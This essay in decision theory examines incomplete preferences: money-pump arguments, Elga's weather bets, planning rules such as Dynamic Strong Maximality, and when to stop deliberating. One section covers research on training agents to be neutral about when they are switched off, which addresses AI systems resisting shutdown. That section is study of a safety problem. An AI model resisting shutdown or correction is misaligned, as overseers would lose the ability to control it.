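| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ (skiing, $5 less) | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ (skiing, $10 less) | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B (beach) | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B⁻ (beach, $5 less) | A (skiing for free) |

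She again begins with the last offer.

- **Offer 4** is a choice between B⁻ and A. She has no preference, so she might choose either.
- **Offer 3** lets her take B or go on to a choice between B⁻ and A. Going on might leave her with B⁻, which is worse than B, and it cannot get her anything she prefers to B. The precaution principle requires her to take B.
- **Offer 2** is therefore in effect a choice between A⁻⁻ and B. She has no preference, so she might choose either.
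- **Offer 1** lets her take A⁻ or go on to what is in effect a choice between A⁻⁻ and B. Going on might leave her with A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, and she does not prefer B to A⁻. The precaution principle requires her to take A⁻.

So she pays $5 for a voucher she could have kept by refusing every offer. This pump is forcing, because rationality requires her to accept the only offer she faces. If a small sum is never enough to make her prefer one unranked option to the other, the trader can add more rounds before these four, so that she would pay a large amount at the start to avoid them all.

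Backward induction can be criticized for assuming that the agent would still choose rationally at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson avoids this assumption. He supposes in turn that she could reach Offer 4, Offer 3 or Offer 2 without choosing irrationally, and shows each time that refusing some earlier offer would have been irrational.

### Ten premises

The argument does not use transitivity, independence or continuity, but it has ten premises of its own.

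| Premise | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| A gap survives some souring of at least one option | Distinguishes a gap from a tie; Gustafsson stipulates this |
| If a gap survives a souring of one option, it survives some souring of the other | Ensures that A⁻, A⁻⁻ and B⁻ all exist |
| Decision-Tree Separability | Clears the buy-back of blame, and leaves both options open at Offers 2 and 4 |
| Giving up X and then choosing a soured X is irrational | Condemns the swap and buy-back together |
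| An irrational sequence contains an irrational choice | Puts the blame on one of the two |
| Actual later choices do not affect whether a choice is rational | Condemns the swap even if she would never buy the voucher back |
| Backward induction | Lets her treat Offer 2 as a choice between A⁻⁻ and B |
| Knowingly paying for what you could keep for free is irrational | Makes her payment a failure of rationality |
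| Someone with a gap could face these offers | Makes the pump a possible situation |
| Preferences that force irrationality in a possible situation are irrational in every situation | Extends the verdict to people who never meet the trader |

The premises about giving up X, irrational sequences and later choices are used only to derive the precaution principle. Anyone who finds that principle obvious can accept it directly, without those premises.

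Such pumps are rarer for policies than for vouchers. A supplier could make the four offers to a clinic that has not yet treated anybody. But once a thousand patients have received the longer-life treatment, nobody can offer the clinic a policy that gives those same patients the other treatment from the start. This does not refute Gustafsson, because his argument needs only one possible situation in which someone faces these offers.

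### Two bets on the weather

Gaps that come from imprecise beliefs face a similar challenge. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, describes an agent who will receive two offers, one immediately after the other. If the bets are on tomorrow's weather, they look like this:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet against rain | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet on rain | win $15 | lose $10 |
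| Both bets | gain $5 | gain $5 |

She cares only about money, and each dollar matters to her as much as the last. She knows that both bets are coming and that she will not change her mind about the weather between them. Elga's main premise is that refusing both bets would be irrational, because taking both would earn her $5 whatever the weather.

An agent with one exact probability for rain never refuses both bets. She accepts the bet against rain if she thinks the chance of rain is below 60 percent and the bet on rain if she thinks it is above 40 percent, and at least one of these is always true. But suppose another agent thinks her evidence supports every probability from 10 to 80 percent. For her, the bet against rain has an expected gain of anywhere from −$5 to $12.50, and the bet on rain anywhere from −$7.50 to $10. If she judges each bet by itself, maximality and E-admissibility both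 permit her to refuse it. She may therefore refuse both bets and miss the $5 she was certain to gain by accepting both.

Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. One way to avoid this conclusion is for her to evaluate bets at the middle of her range, 45 percent, so that a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to her. But if her evidence is too thin to support an exact probability, it is odd for it to support an exact price.

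Another way is to let the agent's actions sharpen her beliefs. After refusing the bet against rain, she would narrow her range to between 60 and 80 percent, and would then accept the bet on rain. Elga objects that refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather. By the proposal's reasoning, putting on a rain poncho would also make her confident that it will rain. *Decision making under indeterminacy* (Williams 2013) considers a related proposal for questions with no determinate answer, in which an agent who has to act makes up her mind, even if her basis is arbitrary. That seems less strange for the doubtful clinic member, who is unsure how much a restricted year of life is worth, than for someone forecasting rain.

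Worst-case choice also avoids the loss. Elga first claimed otherwise, but corrected this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). An agent who looks ahead sees that if she accepts the bet against rain, she will then accept the bet on rain too, because both together guarantee $5, while the bet against rain alone has a worst expected result of −$5. If she refuses the bet against rain, she will also refuse the bet on rain, since its worst expected result is −$7.50. She is therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so she accepts the bet against rain. The rule has other drawbacks, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

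Following Gustafsson's general rule of precaution also protects her. If she refuses the bet against rain, she may end up with neither bet, which is worse than having both. If she accepts it, she will end up with that bet alone or with both, and she does not prefer any possible result of refusing over either of these, so the rule requires her to accept. But following the same rule loses her money in the Precaution Money Pump, which also works if we replace the holidays with keeping her money and betting on rain. Gustafsson's pump is therefore harder to escape than the two bets.

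### What if she knows how she will choose?

The precaution principle seems least plausible for an agent who can predict her own choices. Suppose she always picks the beach when she has no preference, and she knows this. She can safely swap her skiing voucher for the beach voucher, because she is certain to keep it. The precaution principle still forbids the swap, to guard against her buying back the skiing voucher, which she knows she will refuse to do.

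This habit also defeats the Precaution Money Pump. At Offer 4 she would choose B⁻ over A, so at Offer 3 she would take B. At Offers 1 and 2 she would pick the beach over a skiing holiday that costs extra, so she would refuse both and end up with the beach holiday for free. If she always picked skiing instead, she would refuse all four offers and keep A for free.

She does not even need to be certain. Suppose one of her utility functions gives the beach 10 points and skiing 0, another gives skiing 10 and the beach 0, and both count each $5 as one point. Suppose also that she would settle Offer 2 by tossing a coin and would take B at Offer 3. On the first function, paying at Offer 1 scores −1, while refusing gives her an even chance of −2 or 10, which averages 4. On the second, paying scores 9 and refusing averages 4. So she has no preference between paying and refusing, and expected utility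 theory without completeness does not require her to pay. She would prefer to pay only if she thought that refusing gave her at most a one in twelve chance of ending up with the beach.

If she were indifferent between A⁻ and B, any risk of A⁻⁻ would be a good reason to take A⁻. But if there is a gap between them, a small risk need not settle the choice, just as a small bonus does not. The precaution principle seems to treat the gap as indifference.

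#### Gustafsson's replies

Gustafsson answers that his derivation makes no assumption about what the agent believes about her later choices. Even if she is certain she will keep the beach voucher, swapping and then buying back would be irrational, and the buy-back would not be the irrational part. He suspects that people who find her certainty relevant are thinking that it would be irrational for her to break her own tie-breaking rule. That thought conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

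A better objection uses a case in which she has good evidence that she will keep the beach voucher, makes the swap, and then surprises herself by paying $5 to go skiing. When she made the swap, she reasonably expected a free beach holiday. When she paid the $5, she could no longer go skiing for free. So she never knowingly paid for something she could still have kept. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested a similar case to Gustafsson, as an example of an irrational sequence in which no single choice is irrational.

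Gustafsson replies that a ban on the sequence could not have guided her at either moment. That may be a good reason to deny that she was irrational over the whole sequence while reasonable at every step. But we can also deny this by saying that she made a reasonable forecast that turned out to be wrong, and was never irrational. Then giving up X and later choosing a soured X is not always irrational, and the precaution principle loses its support for agents who can predict their own choices.

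Other critics agree that the swap and buy-back are irrational together, but they think an agent who has given up A should not later accept A⁻, so they reject Decision-Tree Separability. In an online exchange with someone who proposed a policy of this kind, Gustafsson objected that none of the options still available is better than A⁻, so the agent has no reason to rule it out, even if she remembers that she could have had A.

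He makes the same point about plans. Suppose she planned to refuse all four offers and keep A, but is now tempted by B⁻ at Offer 4. She never preferred A to B⁻. Her reason for not planning to end up with B⁻ was presumably that she could have had B instead. Now that B is unavailable, that reason no longer applies, and he sees nothing irrational in her taking B⁻.

Elga has a parallel argument about Sally, an agent who has imprecise beliefs about rain and cares only about money. In one case she refuses a bet against rain and is then offered a bet on rain. In another case she is offered only the bet on rain. That bet has the same possible payoffs in both cases, and Sally has the same beliefs about the weather. Since nothing she cares about differs, Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept the bet on rain in one case and leave it optional in the other.

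This is persuasive if an agent should judge each choice only by the outcomes still possible. Critics who judge whole plans can reply that refusing both bets was a dominated policy from the start, and so was swapping the voucher and buying it back. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions without those assumptions. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* likewise argues that Elga has not established the principle of sequential choice the argument depends on.

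### If all ten premises are true

Anyone who grants Gustafsson's premises has to accept that a rational agent never has two options that stay unranked when one of them changes slightly. The doubtful member would then have to prefer L to Q, prefer Q to L, or be exactly indifferent between them. The argument doesn't establish which attitude she should adopt. It also doesn't show that she will lose anything by remaining undecided, since she may never face the offers that would exploit her.

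*There are no coherence theorems* stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. It also distinguishes the claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom from the prediction that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. This prediction is common in discussions of AI safety, but Gustafsson argues only for the claim about rationality.

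The dispute over completeness also affects transitivity and independence, because Gustafsson's arguments for both axioms use completeness as a premise. Someone who rejects the precaution principle and leaves some options unranked would therefore need other reasons to accept them.

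## Can planning whole policies prevent the loss without completing the ranking?

Suppose an agent cannot rank a safari against a scuba-diving holiday, and adding $50 of spending money to either one would not make her prefer it. On Monday she has to put $50 into one of two boxes, one holding the safari tickets and the other the scuba tickets. On Tuesday she takes one box home. She knows all this in advance. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, calls this the holiday puzzle and credits it to the philosopher Brian Hedden.

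If she puts the $50 in the safari box, her options on Tuesday are the safari with $50 and scuba diving without it. She prefers neither to the other, so maximality permits her to take the scuba box. She would then go diving without the $50 she could have had by putting it in the scuba box on Monday, even though no trader exploited her.

Three attractive claims conflict here:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
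- An option is permissible whenever the agent prefers no available option to it.
- It is irrational to put the money in one box and then take the other.

Hedden seems to accept that taking the other box is rational, while Elga denies that preferences can be incomplete. Seamus Bradley gives up the claim about permissibility.

### Picking without a preference

He keeps most of what maximality requires. An option is still impermissible if the agent prefers another to it, and still permissible if she finds it at least as good as every other. On Tuesday neither condition applies to either box, so something other than her preferences could settle which box she may take.

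For this he uses the idea of picking, from a 1977 paper by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. A shopper in front of identical cans of soup has no reason to choose one over another, but she must pick one or go without. Any way of picking will do when options tie, but Bradley thinks some ways are more rational than others when options are unranked. He favours picking so that the whole sequence of choices is coherent. By putting the money in the safari box, the agent commits herself to picking that box on Tuesday, even if she made no conscious plan. Similarly, people who assert something commit themselves to its logical consequences, including those they have never thought about.

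Bradley explains why such a commitment never goes against her preferences by treating each way of completing them as an adviser, which he calls an avatar. Some of her advisers favour the safari and others favour diving. On Monday they all agree that diving without the $50 is a bad plan, because diving with it is available. Once the money is in the safari box, diving with it is no longer possible, and some of the advisers who favour diving now recommend diving without it. The other advisers still recommend the safari box, so she can pick it without going against a preference.

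Bradley argues that this holds more generally. If at least one adviser approves of a whole sequence of choices, the agent can commit to it and each step will still be open to her. His argument is informal and assumes that her preferences stay the same and that each adviser is consistent over time.

A simpler solution would be to pick one adviser on Monday and obey them from then on. Bradley objects that the agent could then never choose a good compromise that no adviser ranks first, such as the policy that scored (4, 4) when its rivals scored (10, 0) and (0, 10). But his own guarantee covers only sequences that some adviser approves of, so he has not shown that an agent who likes compromises can always stay coherent.

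Elga's objection to plans applies here too, since the boxes on Tuesday hold the same things whether the agent filled them or found them that way. Bradley replies that what she may *choose* depends only on her present preferences, and that only *picking* depends on the past. Someone who accepts Decision-Tree Separability will probably think this distinction only renames the violation.

His better answer is to ask what else she should go by. She has to pick somehow, and if she makes a habit of honouring her commitments, she never needlessly gives up money. That is a good reason to adopt the habit but a weaker reason to follow it on a particular occasion, because she does not prefer the safari with $50 to the diving she would be giving up.

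### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling a series of choices.

- A **naive** agent looks at all the plans still open to her, selects one she likes best and takes its first step. At the next choice she looks again, without having asked whether she would follow through.
- A **sophisticated** agent predicts her later choices, starting with the last one, and then selects the best plan she can expect to carry out.
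- A **resolute** agent selects a plan at the start and carries it out, even if she would later prefer to do something else.

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, a naive agent who follows maximality may swap her skiing voucher (A) for the beach voucher (B), intending to keep B. Once she has B, buying skiing back for $5 (A⁻) is also permissible, and she might do it. A sophisticated agent tries to predict that last choice, but her preferences don't determine it. A resolute agent who planned to keep B keeps it.

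Resolute choice is hard to defend for agents with circular preferences. The academic who met the dean could plan to end up with one of the posts without paying, but whichever post she picked, she would have to turn down an offer she preferred to it.

An agent with a gap in her preferences never has to do this. Her plan is to keep B when she could have A⁻, and since she does not prefer A⁻ to B, the plan only settles a choice that her preferences leave open.

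### Three rules and two series of offers

An agent who plans ahead should avoid sure losses and also take sure gains. The Single-Souring Money Pump (the souring case) tests whether she avoids a loss. In the sweetening case, she can swap A for B and then swap B for A⁺, which is skiing with an extra $20. She misses the sure gain if she ends up with plain A.

The AI researcher John Wentworth once suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. In the souring case, the agent keeps A and avoids a loss. In the sweetening case, it refuses the first swap because it doesn't prefer B to A, so it is never offered A⁺.

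Elliott Thornley, who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, proposed that an agent should never take an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. In the souring case, the agent may swap A for B, but she may not then take A⁻. This rule does not help in the sweetening case, because an agent who keeps A has turned down only B, and A is not worse than B. Thornley therefore added that she should not settle for an option if she can see a way to get one she prefers. Under this second rule, she must swap A for B, and may then keep B or go on to A⁺.

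Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a third rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, which gives the same verdicts as Thornley's full rule in both cases.

| Rule | Souring case: possible results | Sweetening case: possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's | A | A |
| Thornley's, looking back only | A or B | A, B or A⁺ |
| Thornley's, looking both ways | A or B | B or A⁺ |
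| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | B or A⁺ |

#### Strong maximality

Petersen's rule builds on one from the philosopher Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley thinks that an agent with incomplete preferences need not have fully transitive ones, and gives the example of a teacher who knows her students' marks only as ranges.

| Student | Maths | English |
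|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better in a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. Ann is better than Bob in maths and no worse in English, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Bob and Carol are each better in one subject, so she ranks them equal. Ann's ranges overlap with Carol's in both subjects, so she leaves that pair unranked.

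If the teacher has to give a prize to one of the students, maximality rules out only Bob. But she ranks Carol exactly equal to Bob, so it seems wrong to permit one and not the other. Strong maximality permits an option X from a set S if and only if there are no options Y and Z in S such that Y ≻ Z and a chain of indifferences within S connects X to Z. The chain may have no steps, in which case Z is X. To apply the rule, the teacher crosses out every student who is worse than another, then crosses out everyone she ranks equal to a crossed-out student, repeating this second step until there is nobody else to cross out, which leaves only Ann.

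One could reply that the teacher should have left Bob and Carol unranked, since each is better at something and they were never equal. If her preferences are transitive, strong maximality permits the same options as maximality, so the change makes no difference to the clinic's doubtful member or to the agent with the vouchers.

The rule needs a weak form of consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. If X₁ ≽ X₂, X₂ ≽ X₃ and so on down to Xₙ, then the agent must not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁. Richard Bradley proves that with finitely many options, strong maximality leaves at least one option in every set if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy this condition.

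#### Petersen's refinement

Dynamic Strong Maximality applies this to plans. It permits a plan at a given point if and only if

- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among those still available, and
- (b) no other plan that satisfies (a) was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

In the souring case, the agent prefers A to A⁻, so at the start she may plan to end up with A or B, but not with A⁻. Once she has swapped A for B, B and A⁻ both satisfy condition (a). But of the two, only B was acceptable at the start, so condition (b) requires her to keep it.

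The rule also keeps her from paying in Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, where she paid $5 at once for fear of what she might do later. Of the pump's five results, only A and B are acceptable at the start, so she refuses to pay at the first two offers. If she reaches the last offer, a choice between A and B⁻, she keeps A, because B⁻ was never acceptable. A clinic that has moved from L⁺ to Q can use the same rule. If it knew from the start that L would be offered later, it must refuse L, because it could have had L⁺.

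### What Petersen proves

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain when its preferences allowed it to do better. His propositions cover finite decision trees.

| How the agent chooses | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, without foresight | Strong maximality | No forced loss, if there are no chance events |
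| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Invulnerable without chance events, and with most kinds of chance event |
| Sophisticated | Strong maximality | No guarantee |
| Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Invulnerable with or without chance events |
| Resolute | Any rule that selects an undominated plan | Invulnerable by construction |

For naive and sophisticated agents, the main result is that a plan is permissible at one point exactly when the rest of it is permissible at the next. So the agent never comes to regard a permissible plan as impermissible, or the reverse. When a plan involves chance events, the proofs assume that her preferences stay the same throughout and that she values the plan by averaging over the situations it might lead to.

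The result for naive agents also holds only if an event's probability does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This excludes versions of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees what is in the boxes before she chooses, and the predictor filled them according to what it predicted she would do after seeing the contents. The result for sophisticated agents covers those cases too.

Petersen also shows that sophisticated choice with strong maximality alone is not enough to prevent the loss. When backward induction reaches a choice that the agent's preferences do not settle, the agent splits the problem into several versions, each assuming a different pick, and compares their solutions. This can still go wrong because backward induction compares options locally. B and A⁻ are both permissible when they are the only options, but adding A makes A⁻ impermissible while B remains permissible.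 An agent who looks only at the last pair cannot see this difference, so she needs condition (b) to take account of what she could have had.

These results show that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not lose money. They do not show that rationality requires the agent to follow condition (b), or even permits it. Gustafsson would say that once A is gone, the agent has no reason to refuse A⁻. But a committee can adopt the condition as a standing rule without settling that dispute, because following it never requires members to act against a preference.

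### Does the ranking become complete anyway?

Wentworth later changed his mind. He and David Lorell now argue that an agent with gaps in its ranking will fill them if it gets the chance. They picture such an agent as a group whose members each have a veto, such as two friends sharing a pizza. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

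Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and will be offered a swap from mushroom to anchovy, then one from anchovy to pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. Before the offers come, they could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto and David gives up his if a coin lands heads. They will then always have anchovy after the first offer, and will swap it for pepperoni half the time. Anchovy is as likely as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, so both are better off. However the coin lands, a single ranking with at most one tie now fits every swap they make. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent that avoids dominated policies will end up maximising a utility function.

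The argument depends on the friends judging each swap by itself. If they looked ahead and used Thornley's or Petersen's rule, they would see that mushroom can lead to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They would then never end up with mushroom, even without a contract. If they don't know which offers will come but can assign them probabilities, Petersen's results for chance events apply. The argument is stronger when a designer with foresight is building an agent without it, because the designer can improve the agent's results by filling the gaps in its preferences in advance.

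#### Permitted choices and actual ones

Petersen considers a related worry, which he calls trammelling, that an agent following his rule through many choices might gradually come to behave as if its ranking were complete. His reply uses Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices that an agent's preferences permit, those they make mandatory and those the agent actually makes. A mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction, might start walking towards the hay. We can then predict that it will eat, but its first steps do not show that it preferred the hay, because it could just as well have walked towards the water.

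This reply assumes that the agent knew its options from the start. Suppose the clinic chose Q over L⁺, and only later learns that it can switch from Q to L. Petersen's extended rule for such surprises requires the clinic to stay with Q because it could have had L⁺. L and Q are unranked, but the clinic's past now makes Q mandatory. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling.

He proves that it has limits if there are no chance events. If a surprise gives the agent new routes but no new outcomes, her choice remains just as open. For surprises that bring new outcomes, he sorts all outcomes into classes. The agent can rank any two outcomes in the same class, but can't rank outcomes from different classes. However many choices she faces, the best outcomes in one class never become mandatory over the best in another. For example, if no amount of money could make her rank skiing against the beach,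 the best skiing holiday and the best beach holiday will always both be permissible.

Most of the gaps in the earlier examples do not meet this condition. The doubtful member cannot rank L against Q, but she can rank a 40-year version of L against both. That version would have to be in the same class as both L and Q, which is impossible if L and Q belong to different classes. Another of his results needs only transitive preferences. It says that the choice between unranked outcomes stays open if the agent prefers no outcome to any of them, including outcomes she can't currently reach. This requirement is also hard to meet, since almost any holiday would be better with another $20.

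#### Has the completion only moved to the first step?

Wentworth replies that Petersen's agent completes its ranking at the start. It chooses one of several acceptable plans, and from then on acts just like an agent with a complete ranking that favours that plan. We may be unable to predict which ranking that will be, but Wentworth does not think this matters much.

An example with two holidays suggests he is right about how the agent behaves. This year she can have skiing, or the beach plus $20. Next year she can have skiing plus $20, or the beach. She does not care what order she takes her holidays in.

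| This year | Next year | Acceptable at the start? | Complete ranking that would select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | Skiing + $20 | yes | Skiing far above the beach |
| Beach + $20 | Beach | yes | The beach far above skiing |
| Beach + $20 | Skiing + $20 | yes | Skiing and the beach equal |
| Skiing | Beach | no | None |

The last plan is unacceptable because she could have both holidays and $40. An agent who applied maximality to each year separately might still follow this plan, since neither choice goes against her preferences. By planning both years together, she rules out the one plan that no complete ranking would select. Walley's theorem that maximality and E-admissibility coincide when an agent can choose lotteries suggests that this is typical. Under its conditions, every plan that survives maximality is best according to at least one of her functions, so an observer who sees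 her carry out one cannot show that she has a gap.

The gap still affects which plans she might adopt. If we added $5 to one of the three acceptable plans, the others would remain acceptable, whereas an agent who was indifferent between the three would have to choose the one with the extra $5. She also has no reason to pay to exchange one acceptable plan for another. So Petersen seems to be right that her preferences remain incomplete, although each thing she does fits a complete ranking.

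This is enough for the clinic, because the committee can avoid losing a month of life per patient without pretending to know whether L is better than Q. But an agent who plans can still steer between unranked outcomes. In the sweetening case, both Thornley's full rule and Petersen's require the agent to trade her skiing voucher for the beach voucher, though she has no preference between them, because a better skiing voucher may follow.

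### Agents trained not to care how long they run

Thornley proposes using gaps to build AI agents that do not resist being switched off. Such an agent would have preferences only between histories of the same length, so it would have no preference about when it shuts down. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, to behave this way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes their design. The agents collect coins on a small grid and can make the game last longer by stepping on a button. The reward function discounts rewards for histories of the same length, which encourages the agents to vary how long they play.

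Cullen and colleagues score each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l), where p(l) is the probability that the game has length l. With two possible lengths, it is 0 for an agent that always plays the same length and 1 for an agent that plays each half the time. To calculate usefulness, they divide the coins the agent collects at each length by the most it could expect to collect at that length, then average the results, weighted by p(l). The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

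Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game offers ten. An agent that always plays the long game collects ten coins, while a perfectly neutral one averages 5.5, yet both have a Usefulness of 1. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thorstad doubts that the danger of agents resisting shutdown is well enough established to justify the loss.

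Choosing at random does not by itself show that an agent has a gap, because an indifferent agent could do the same. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also show that people choosing between incomparable options may randomise and reverse their choices, and so look imperfectly rational. Adding coins to the long game is a better test, because an indifferent agent would switch to the long game, while an agent with a gap could go on randomising. The behaviour Thorstad objects to would pass this test, provided that the agent still collects as many coins as it can at each length. Even then, the agent might have a complete ranking of whole series of games in which mixed lengths rank highest, because the training rewards variety.

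## What should an agent do when deliberation ends without a winner?

The clinic can judge plans as wholes to avoid ending up with L when it could have had L⁺. Several acceptable plans may remain, such as giving every patient L⁺ or giving every patient Q, and the clinic has to adopt one. Before it does, the committee must decide whether another month of meetings is worth the time.

### When to stop deliberating

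Fredkin's paradox, an observation by the physicist Edward Fredkin, is that the more equal two options seem, the harder it is to choose between them, even though the choice matters less. An agent may therefore spend the most time on its least important decisions.

In theory, the time needed to decide can grow without limit. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport explains this in *Buridan's Principle* with the old story of an ass that starves because it stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay. Lamport found a psychology paper on how long people take to choose between nearly equal alternatives. Its formula gave an infinite time for exactly equal alternatives, but its author drew a curve with a finite peak through the data and did not mention the discrepancy.

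Fredkin's paradox seems to imply that an agent should toss a coin whenever two options look close, which makes sense when choosing between cans of soup. But two policies can have equal *expected* values because nobody knows much about them, and one may still be far better than the other.

Suppose the committee expects L and Q to do equally well. Let D be the true value of L minus the true value of Q, and suppose D has a normal distribution (a bell curve) around zero with standard deviation s. If the committee could learn D before choosing, it would adopt L whenever D was positive and Q otherwise. Compared with adopting Q at once, it would gain D in the first case and nothing in the second. Its average gain would be

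E[max(D, 0)] = ∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) dx = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.4s.

The integral of x · e^(−x²/2s²) from zero to infinity is s², because the integrand is the derivative of −s² · e^(−x²/2s²), which rises by s² over that range. Dividing by s√(2π) gives the result. By symmetry, the gain is the same if the committee would otherwise have adopted L.

If s is half a quality-adjusted year, knowing which policy is better is worth about 0.2 years per patient, or ten weeks. For one patient, that might justify a few days of reading. For ten thousand patients, it comes to 2,000 years, so the committee should not choose by coin flip yet.

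An agent should stop deliberating when the expected gain from another round is less than the value of the resources it would use. No round can be worth more than learning D exactly, which is worth 0.4s. A round that yields only an estimate of D is worth less. If the estimate and D are jointly normal with correlation r, the round is worth 0.4rs. A review that accounts for a quarter of the variance in D has r = 0.5, so it is worth half as much as learning D exactly.

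Further deliberation quickly loses value as one policy pulls ahead. If L leads by one standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty, s, resolving that uncertainty completely is worth only 0.08s. If L leads by two, it is worth less than 0.01s. For a given s, deliberation is therefore worth most when the options look exactly equal, and Fredkin's paradox justifies hurrying only when s is small.

#### Deliberating about deliberation

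To apply the rule, the committee has to estimate s and guess what another meeting would reveal. This also takes time, so the committee must decide how much time to spend on the estimate, and then how much to spend on that decision. Because of this regress, it can't fully optimise when to stop.

The upper limit makes the regress less serious. Thinking about whether to hold a meeting can't be worth more than the best the meeting could achieve, so if that is clearly small, the committee can stop without calculating anything. Otherwise it can follow a rule that nobody has optimised, such as three meetings and then a vote. *Decisions about Decisions* (2023) compares such strategies by when they require work. Some, such as a standing treatment policy, take a lot of work in advance and little at the moment of decision. Others take little work at either point, or leave the hard part to somebody else.

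#### Stopping with a gap

Calculating the value 0.4s requires a single scale and a single probability distribution, and the colleague who accepts any response rate from 50 to 75 percent has no such distribution. Suppose a larger trial would reveal the rate at a cost of 0.1 quality-adjusted years per patient. If the rate is 50 percent, the clinic will adopt Q after the trial and get 13.4, which is better than adopting L now (12.25) but worse than adopting Q now (13.5). If the rate is 75 percent, it will adopt L after the trial and get about 14.8, which is better than adopting Q now but worse than adopting L now. Maximality therefore permits her to run the trial or to adopt either policy without it, so her preferences also leave open when to stop deliberating.

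If the doubtful member thinks the policies are on a par, or that nobody can ever know how they rank, she can't expect another meeting to reveal D. She should keep deliberating only if she thinks she might change her mind for a good reason.

### Ways to select

Once the committee stops deliberating, it needs a procedure for selecting a policy without judging that policy to be better than the others. A procedure that works for an exact tie may work badly for a gap in the committee's preferences, where it ranks neither policy above the other but doesn't consider them equally good either.

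| Method | Exactly equal policies | Unranked policies |
|---|---|---|
| Picking | Costs nothing | Safe once, but later picks must fit earlier ones |
| Tossing a coin | Costs nothing | Safe if one toss settles the whole plan |
| Keeping the status quo | Best if switching costs anything | Prevents some losses but can miss gains |
| Deferring | Pointless | Useful if the gap might close |
| Using a secondary criterion | Harmless | Safe if it never overrides a preference |
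| Committing oneself | Little point | Suitable, if commitments create reasons |

#### Picking and tossing coins

Buridan's ass, like Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's soup shopper, has to pick. It has an excellent reason to eat some hay and lacks only a reason to eat from one bale rather than the other. *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?* likewise argues that it is perfectly reasonable to choose an option without a sufficient reason for it.

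Few people would want to pick a career or a country to live in the way they pick soup. Ullmann-Margalit suggests in *Opting* that decision theory applies mainly to medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. The big ones transform the person who makes them. The later *Difficult Choices* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2007) describes how people cope with hard choices by escaping them, reducing them to easier ones, or adopting a strategy for how to decide.

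Picking once between unranked options goes against no preference, however big the decision. But *Randomization vs. Selection* (Danan, 2010) shows that an agent who systematically randomises between noncomparable options can lose money over a chain of decisions, and that deliberately selecting one of them can prevent the loss. Suppose the clinic starts with L⁺ and tosses a coin to decide whether to move to Q. If it moves, it tosses again to decide whether to move from Q to L. It has a one in four chance of ending up with L. If it always selected Q instead, it would move once and stay there.

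An indifferent committee can toss a coin as often as it likes, because it would refuse to switch from L⁺ to Q. The undecided committee can also toss a coin, but only once, to choose between keeping L⁺ and moving permanently to Q.

Lotteries are also useful when the options are unlikely to be exactly equal but the scores are unreliable. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, report that explicit randomisation is increasingly used where evaluations are error-prone, such as in scientific peer review, although they call current methods ad hoc. A funder who draws lots among the closest proposals avoids treating every small difference in score as a difference in quality. But if the scores contain some information, the lottery discards part of it. Individuals also often make different choices from the same options, which could be deliberate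 randomisation, but Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, note that changing preferences could also explain this.

#### Staying put, waiting and using another criterion

If two policies are exactly equal and switching costs one dollar, staying with the current one is better. If the policies are unranked, a one-dollar cost doesn't make staying better, so the committee needs another reason to stay. Wentworth's original rule, to switch only to something strictly preferred, gives the committee a reason because it prevents sure losses, though it also misses some sure gains. But under this rule, how patients are treated depends on which policy the clinic already had.

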